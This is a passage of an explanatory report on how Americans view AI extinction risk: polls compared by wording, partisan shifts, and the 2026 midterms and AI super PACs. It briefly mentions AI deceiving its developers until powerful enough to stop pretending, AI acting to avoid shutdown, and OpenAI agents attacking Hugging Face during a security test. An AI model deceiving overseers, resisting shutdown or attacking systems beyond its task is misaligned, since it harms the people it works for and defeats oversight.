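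- **Engineers can work on deception.** A system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Its developers can examine its insides, though, and can use other AI to catch it.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen.

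The asteroid comparison is useful, but measuring an asteroid is safe, while some of the evidence about superintelligence may arrive only when somebody builds one. That is why the MIRI writers want to stop earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of setting speculative risks aside, and disputes that AI will spread slowly and that control can work without alignment.

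Others dispute whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that continued improvement will eventually pass the human level. Pinker's point rules out an all-knowing machine, but a system would not need to know everything to defeat the people trying to switch it off.

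Events in 2026 have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's views on the economy more than their views on safety. Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), could still cite ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5%. But they conceded that someone misusing AI doesn't have to wait for companies to adopt it. An AI acting on its own wouldn't have to wait either. They had expected most of the danger to come from deploying AI, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, before anyone had given them real work. In their favor, the attack was noticed and did little economic damage.

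In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls extinction threats "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them, but he and Kapoor oppose drastic laws based on them. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and worsen the harms they expect, such as inequality and surveillance. They also argue that it would gain little time, because rivals can match the best models within months and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to guard. The MIRI writers think advanced chips could serve that purpose.

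Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools fix security weaknesses in their computers. Much of this would be worth doing whoever is right about superintelligence. But they also favor making powerful AI widely available so that no company or government can monopolize it, and they admit that if they are wrong, this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence.

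## How many Americans fear extinction from AI

Many Americans take the danger more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but published estimates range from about a quarter of Americans to about three quarters. The pollsters surveyed different samples at different times, but most of the gap comes from the questions they asked and the answers they let people choose.

### Four polls compared

In early summer 2026, The Argument, a political magazine, found that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, the lowest figure in four polls (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had found the previous October that 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, Politico and the London research firm Public First got 63% by counting everyone who saw at least a moderate risk (The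 Blaze 2026, *Poll*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

| Poll | When and who | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity", as a prediction for "some point in the future" | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely, 14% not likely at all |
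| Politico and Public First, reported by The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults online | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

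Sampling error can't explain a range of 46 points. A simple random sample of 1,770 people has a margin of error of 2.3 points, and YouGov reported a margin of only 3.1. Timing doesn't explain the range either, since The Argument got its low figure seven months after Yahoo got one twice as high. None of the four sponsors is an AI company or a campaign group. The Argument polled only registered voters, which may have lowered its result a little, because voters tend to be older and older Americans worry less about AI ending humanity.

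### Likelihood, risk and concern

Evan Hubinger, who estimates the risk at more than 10%, could truthfully have told The Argument's pollsters that extinction was unlikely and Quinnipiac's that he was very concerned.

In Politico's poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk makes 37%, and adding those who saw a moderate one makes 63%. Politico chose the widest total, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That is fair, since a moderate risk is still a risk, but a hurried reader might think 63% expect it to happen. Nobody knows what probability people had in mind when they chose "moderate", and one person might have meant 1% while another meant 30%.

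Quinnipiac's question set an even lower bar. Respondents only had to be somewhat concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. People can survive such a threat, as they have survived the threat of nuclear weapons for decades.

A question about a vaguer harm can produce the same number. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Serious harm could mean unemployment or a cyberattack. Readers who saw "three quarters of Americans" in reports of both polls might easily think the polls measured the same fear.

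Americans seem to give similar answers when asked whether they are "concerned" about extinction from AI and whether they think it is "likely". An earlier YouGov poll, in April 2023, asked the same people both questions, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity while 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. The answers can differ much more for other dangers. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was a likely end for humanity but only 42% were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. Vague descriptions of the danger probably raise the figure for AI more than the word "concerned" does.

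The share of Americans who say they fear extinction from AI falls most when a poll makes them choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 people pick up to three of eleven possible causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence", which came fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). About seven weeks earlier, 43% of a similar YouGov sample had been concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be right, because somebody who worries about AI may still think three other things are more dangerous. AI also came fifth in 2023, when YouGov ranked nine causes by how many people were concerned about them.

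### What "somewhat likely" means

Yahoo's 53% is the hardest of the four figures to interpret. YouGov gave people five predictions about AI and four possible answers to each, but no "not sure" option. On the previous question, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% had chosen "not sure". If the same share had chosen it for the prediction about destruction, and the rest had divided as the whole sample did, the 53% would have been 46%.

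Answers to the other predictions suggest that many respondents used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". 61% thought it likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. These shares total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely, though very few can have firmly expected both. Similarly, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% thought its effect on humanity would be mostly negative. At least 6% therefore called destruction likely without calling AI mostly bad for humanity.

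Survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a pseudo-opinion. Such answers are common on subjects people have rarely thought about. Respondents may also guess what the pollster hopes to hear, or take a cue from earlier questions. Yahoo's respondents had gone through as many as 22 questions about AI before they reached the prediction about destruction. Several were about people mistaking AI content for the real thing, becoming addicted to chatbots or falling in love with them.

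"At some point in the future" also sets no time limit, and people see much more danger over a long period than a short one. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought so about the next thousand years. A person who expects AI to cause human extinction in 2900 would count toward Yahoo's 53% but has little reason to want an emergency law.

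The strongest answers are probably more reliable. In Yahoo's poll, 20% called the destruction of humanity very likely. Politico found that 17% thought it almost certain, and 16% of YouGov's June 2025 sample were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions differ, but in each poll about a sixth to a fifth of adults felt strongly.

Quinnipiac found that 38% of people were very concerned, about twice the 17% in Politico's poll who were almost certain. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may have become alarmed after Coxon's resignation on 8 September, but Politico also polled after the resignation. The gap is partly due to people worrying a lot about extinction without being sure it will happen. Quinnipiac's respondents could also be very concerned about a threat that might never lead to extinction.

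### YouGov's test of its own wording

In April 2023 YouGov tested whether the design of one of its poll questions had affected the result. It had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned. Readers and journalists had commented on the design. The question came straight after one about pausing AI development, which quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". People might also have felt that they had to accept that AI could end humanity before they answered.

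YouGov repeated the question between 7 and 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens, after making several changes:

- It moved the question about a pause to a later place in the survey and dropped one about AI overtaking human intelligence.
- It first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within various periods from ten years to a million.
- It let people say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and asked only the others how concerned they were.
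- It asked about AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction.

The total was 46% again, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Only 10% said it was impossible.

This is good evidence that the first result was not an accident of one questionnaire. But YouGov made all the changes at once, and some might have cancelled others out. Removing the quotation about "profound risks" should have lowered concern, while going through a list of ways for humanity to end might have raised it. The same poll has a sign of the second effect. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The general figure should have been at least as high, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find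 a specific event more believable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause helps people imagine extinction, and every poll about AI and extinction names AI.

YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of the question about a pause. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with a bare question, 61% with a version quoting the open letter, and 60% with a version that also gave the critics' case. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, but only about 333 people answered each version. The margin of error on the difference between any two versions is therefore about seven points, so YouGov could easily have missed a modest effect. The version quoting the letter had got 69% in the larger poll soon after the letter appeared. Its eight-point drop within weeks, with the same wording, suggests that the news or the order of the questions mattered at least as much as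 the phrasing.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

In October 2025, the month of its statement, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 adults. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has an interest in the results. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66% thought the "potential extinction of humanity" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% thought it was a bad one.

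The respondents had first read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. The text they read also mentioned enormous benefits, and the survey asked about those too. For instance, 67% considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to go ahead. The survey was not one-sided, but it presented superhuman AI as a real project that might soon succeed, and many respondents had probably never considered it before.

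Even without the description, the 66% would not measure fear. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can still agree that extinction would be a good reason not to build something. Respondents also gave all six risks similar ratings. The lowest, "transformation of human society and values", got 61%, five points below extinction. Many people were probably expressing general unease about the technology.

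The survey found more concern among people who knew more about AI. Among those who scored high on a 16-item test of what AI can do, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with only 48% of those who scored low. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take actions to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believed both would score higher and also have more reason to be afraid, so the scoring itself produces part of the link.

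Some separate evidence links knowledge of AI to fear of extinction. In a YouGov survey of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, MarketingProfs reports. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and age may explain some of the difference. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood AI a great deal, compared with 5% of those 65 and older. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

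Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and describes all of them as randomly selected. It reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000 people, with no adjustment for weighting. YouGov adjusted for weighting in its August 2025 poll of 1,128 people, which raised its margin from 2.9 points to 3.8.

### Fear of machines and fear of people

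Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or autonomous AI agents. Of those polled, 52% chose misuse by humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

If only 33% were more worried about AI acting by itself, at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous AI as their greater worry. The 73% is therefore not a count of people who share the fear of Yudkowsky or Coxon, though some of that 40% may also have that fear, because someone can worry about both dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do harm.

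Banning superintelligence would do a lot to address the fears of the 33% but less to address those of the 52%, who have reason to fear systems that already exist. Screening synthetic DNA orders, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, deals more directly with misuse.

Questions about loss of control alone also get high figures. Yahoo's figure for AI becoming too advanced to control was 63%, ten points higher than its figure for AI destroying humanity, which makes sense if some people expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive. In October 2026 the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People can want this without thinking that loss of control is likely. About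 as many wanted the government to protect workers.

The same person can have both fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the same story, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said that people relate to it. Depending on the question, a pollster could classify him as afraid for his job, afraid of the machines or unsure.

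### One question since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few AI questions that a pollster has kept asking since spring 2023.

| When | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
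| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The ten-point fall between spring 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. The alarm of the first months after ChatGPT and the open letter seems to have faded, even though the technology was improving. Concern then recovered, rising from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June poll of 1,112 people. If the March poll was of similar size, the margin on the change is nearly 6 points, which the rise barely exceeds. The June figure was still slightly below that of 2023, so there was no sign that Americans were more afraid of extinction than they had been two years before.

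In March 2026, YouGov changed the wording to ask about "a technology" ending the human race, and found that 41% were concerned and 45% were not. The figure for AI might have been a few points higher, because people worry more about a named cause, even though concern about any technology should logically be at least as high as concern about AI alone. Concern about AI was probably still near its level of the previous June, so most of any large increase would have come after March.

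YouGov (2026) let 1,099 people tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these, 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% ticked "concerned". Ticking a word takes more initiative than choosing a point on a scale that starts at "somewhat concerned", so the people who say they are somewhat concerned about extinction probably include many who would not bring it up themselves.

YouGov's September 2026 results allow only a rough estimate of the national total. If liberals are about three in ten adults and nobody else's views had changed since 2023, the rise among liberals alone would have lifted the total from 46% to about half. Quinnipiac's national figure for the same month was 73%, which is 12 points higher than YouGov's figure for liberals, the more worried side in its poll. Since the timing was the same, much of the gap must come from the difference between asking about AI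 ending the human race and asking about AI that might threaten it, or from how the two pollsters found and questioned people.

### Liberals and conservatives

The change in who fears extinction from AI is clearer than the change in how many people do. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, while the share of conservatives was nearly unchanged at 44%.

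Democrats seem to have become more worried than Republicans about extinction from AI only recently, with no sign of a lead before the autumn of 2025. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose the most likely causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. By March 2026, Democrats were ahead by 46% to 37% on the question about "a technology". The two questions are different, and the August gap is small enough to be chance.

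The partisan gap is wider on AI's risks in general. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These include risks to jobs, privacy and the environment, and the Associated Press poll found that Democrats are more likely to consider reducing AI's environmental harm highly important.

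Politico's poll shows much more agreement between left and right on the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Grouped by their 2024 vote, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. Most of that gap comes from the middle answer, a "significant" risk, which 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose. On both sides, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

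## How much the fear matters to voters

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 60 of the 3,008 voters polled.

The two answers were also only weakly connected. If 6% of voters gave AI priority and 2% did so while expecting extinction, the other 4% had a different reason. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and for 5 or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes such small numbers imprecise, but at most about one in nine of those who expected extinction made AI a priority.

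The magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far, because people could name only two issues and someone who chose prices and health care may still have cared a lot about AI. But very few voters in early summer 2026 can have been choosing a candidate because they feared extinction.

### AI among the other issues

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 93% of them named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centers. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults and found that economic issues were, by a wide margin, what voters most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about.

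After Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, 69% of adults in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times. The economy was still the top issue for supporters of both parties in October, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), voters who picked their most important issue from a list chose the economy first and the state of democracy second. AI may have risen well above 6% and still been far behind both.

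Data centers mattered much more to voters on election day. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC News's exit poll called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concludes from exit poll results like these that data centers were a top issue for a majority of voters.

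Voters could call as many issues major factors as they liked, so the 56% who named data centers don't make them a top issue. CBS News reports that roughly nine in ten named government corruption and about as many named the cost of living, so data centers ranked well below both. Still, an issue that is crucial to 23% of voters can decide a close race. That figure doesn't show how many of them feared extinction, since a voter may oppose a data center only because of its electricity use.

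### Superintelligence among other AI worries

Extinction also ranks fairly low among people's worries about AI itself. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). *Study Report*, by Travis M., ranks misinformation, including deepfakes, first, followed by scams and manipulation, the use of AI for authoritarian control, and job losses. Superintelligence was thirteenth, just above low-quality AI content and relationships with chatbots.

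All of the top three are harms that people commit using AI. A year later, Quinnipiac similarly found that more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents.

Superintelligence's thirteenth-place ranking understates how concerned people were about it. Its average rating was above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as was the average for every other problem except the possible suffering of AI systems. It was clearly behind the top three, but many of the lower averages were so close together that it might belong several places higher. The study preceded the events of 2026 and did not include data centers.

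Half the participants in the study were not rating extinction, because they saw only a short definition that called superintelligence "hypothetical" and "potentially" harmful to humanity. The other half also read a longer description, which said that a superintelligence going wrong could end all life on earth. Participants who read the longer descriptions of all 16 problems were on average only 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that could be due to chance.

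### How fast people want AI to develop

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but support for stopping it depends on the alternatives a pollster offers.

| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by The Blaze, 13–15 September | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News, September | Pace of development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
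| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times, ended 20 September | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 23% another option or no opinion |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, October | Current speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

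Politico found 48% support for a pause, while Quinnipiac found 30% support for a stop. In Politico's poll, people who only wanted companies to slow down had to choose between pausing and continuing, and many probably chose the pause. The wording may also have raised support for a pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, that answer described AI as already good enough, so a person could choose it without being very frightened.

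Quinnipiac's options come closer to the choices before Congress. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI until a regulator is operating, which resembles what 30% chose. Amodei's pacing proposal is closer to what 47% chose. A politician who cites the combined 77% as support for a pause is counting many people who chose a milder option.

Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, said in TIME's 2024 article *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that voters don't regard stopping AI as an option but think it risky to give the industry free rein, so they want a third option.

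Public support for slowing AI predates the alarm of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey for Colson's institute in which 72% of 1,001 people preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Three years later, only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument ranked AI among their top two issues, so a large majority can want slower AI for years without voting on the issue.

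Slowing AI down is also easy to support when it appears to have no downside for the respondent. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but many of them might have thought this would hurt the companies rather than themselves. They might answer differently if told that a cancer treatment would arrive three years later.

### Safety and the race with China

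Several pollsters have posed a more obvious tradeoff, between caution and the American lead in AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In Colson's 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care over speed.

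Yet CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. The two findings are compatible because Reuters/Ipsos asked people to rank two goals, while CBS asked about only one of them. If more than half want to be faster than China and 73% put safety first, at least 23% of adults must hold both views (50 + 73 − 100).

Voters can want the United States and China to slow down and still want the United States to stay ahead, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. If Johnson is right that a slowdown would lose the lead, these voters can't have both. The polls can't show whether he is right.

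Polls show that Americans put keeping AI under human control ahead of competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Some people may have chosen the safer answer because hardly anyone wants to sound opposed to developing AI "responsibly", but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

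Johnson's argument does have an audience among Republicans. The Los Angeles Times reports that they are more likely than Democrats to call competition with China highly important. In Politico's poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries on AI, even if keeping its advantage meant taking risks.

The argument may have been less useful for winning over anyone else. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said after the midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She was explaining a heavy defeat that had many other causes.

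### The super PACs

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give any to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, started some months later to oppose it. Public First shares its name with the London firm that ran Politico's poll. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

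| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided when the figures came out | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these win rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were already likely to win, many of them with little record on AI. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but endorsed state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose.

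Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two networks in this race, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries. The loss isn't good evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, since many things affect a primary and both sides spent heavily. It also didn't show that fear of AI could win a race for a candidate, even with nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

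The race also hurt the winning side. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and AI systems that might take people's jobs "and maybe kill us all". Leading the Future's explanation was that money is more effective in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

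Committees linked to Leading the Future made their largest general election bet on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million to support her. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost. Republicans backed by Public First also did badly, so party probably mattered more than AI money.

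### AI in the November races

Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" in advertisements that accused Graham of caring more about Trump's data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Miller and colleagues report that Andrews's broad technology platform included stronger protection for children online and a plan to keep phones out of schools.

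Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make his state the center of AI development but, as opposition grew, said it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted after a campaign in which Husted's votes for data center tax breaks were a main issue.

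It's hard to tell how many votes AI changed, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans overall, with Trump's approval at 38% in early exit polls. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers, averaging 3.64 on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), compared with 1.97 for Democrats. To show that support for AI hurt the losers, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts.

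Better evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Of the people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But one survey can't show whether opposition to data centers won votes for Democrats or people who had already decided to vote Democratic picked up the party's view of data centers.

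Extinction was a much smaller part of the campaign. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, raised it in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He used the danger as much to attack the rich as to call for safety. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the broadest state AI laws, both won House seats with Public First's help. Rutinel had made his record on AI central to his campaign, Miller and colleagues report. These victories show that a candidate can campaign on regulating AI and win, but not that extinction was why they won.

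### Why the fear ranks low

Jain's explanation is that people don't see AI doing damage in their own lives, so the danger stays theoretical. Two surveys show signs of this. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In Clearer Thinking's study, 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Extinction would kill the respondents too, but many may expect it to happen long after their own deaths, if at all.

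If the fear matters little to voters because the threat seems distant, it could become important very quickly. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. The Hugging Face attack was also a real event, but it hurt a company rather than voters, and prices were still the bigger issue in November.

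People who feel helpless about AI may still think about the danger all the time. The Los Angeles Times reports that Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said AI was "going to evolve" and that he could do nothing to control it. Voting would not seem to help much either. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and Fox News found voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee it. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on an issue has no reason to base a vote on it, however frightening it is. By contrast, Democrats and Republicans in Congress differ sharply on data centers, and more than half of voters called that subject a major or crucial factor.

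The third possibility is that many people who call extinction likely don't believe it. They may mean that it is possible, or they may have formed the opinion when the pollster asked. This would explain why voters polled by The Argument gave AI about the same priority whether or not they expected extinction. It is probably true of many who choose "somewhat likely", but it is less convincing for the 17% who told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

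Pollsters could test these explanations by asking people who expect AI to cause human extinction when they think it will happen and whether any candidate could change the odds. Those who say "in two hundred years" see the danger as distant, and those who say "soon, but nobody can stop it" feel helpless. People who take back their prediction when asked these questions probably never held it firmly.

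## What made the fear grow

General unease about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed high. Fear of extinction fell in 2024, recovered in 2025 and had grown by September 2026, mostly among liberals. People attribute the growth to ChatGPT, films such as *The Terminator*, campaigns, real incidents, warnings from company insiders and signals from party leaders, but any explanation has to fit this timing.

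### General unease and fear of extinction

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the similar question of whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos have also repeated general questions about AI.

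| What people said | Results over time |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
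| AI has a negative impact on society (The Straits Times, reporting Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

These figures show little effect from the events of summer 2026. Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls, yet the share who saw a negative impact rose by only three points. If the August poll was about as large as the September one, the margin of error on the change is about four points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's two-point fall could also be chance.

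Unease did not level off completely in 2023. Gallup's figure dropped and then recovered, and Quinnipiac's rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, so worry about jobs is a likely reason for the increase. Pew's question also can't show whether people who were already more concerned than excited have since become angry. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026.

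Fear of extinction fell from spring 2023 to a low in late 2024, then recovered in 2025. YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned about it in November 2023, partway through the fall. Pew's figure for how people feel about AI in daily life stayed within two points from August 2023 onward. People can evidently become more or less afraid of extinction without changing their feelings about AI in daily life, so the two may have different causes.

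### ChatGPT and *The Terminator*

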